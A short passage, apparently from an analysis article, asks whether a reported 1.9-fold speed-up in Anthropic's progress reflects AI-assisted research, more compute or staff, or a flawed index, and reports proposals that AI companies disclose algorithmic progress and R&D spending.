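Extra computing can also speed up progress in a way that looks like the effect of AI. METR's finding rules out faster growth in training computing at Anthropic as the cause, but a laboratory can also give its researchers more chips for experiments or hire more people. By the same arithmetic, a 1.9-fold acceleration without faster growth in training computing would require algorithms to improve about three times as fast as before, a remarkable change within a year. Either AI and other inputs have transformed Anthropic's research, the AECI overstates the improvement, or the old relationship between computing and scores no longer holds.

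Better data from the companies could help answer this question. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving and how they divide R&D spending between staff, experiments and agents. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, making existing ones faster with AI will soon achieve little too, unless computing power keeps pace.
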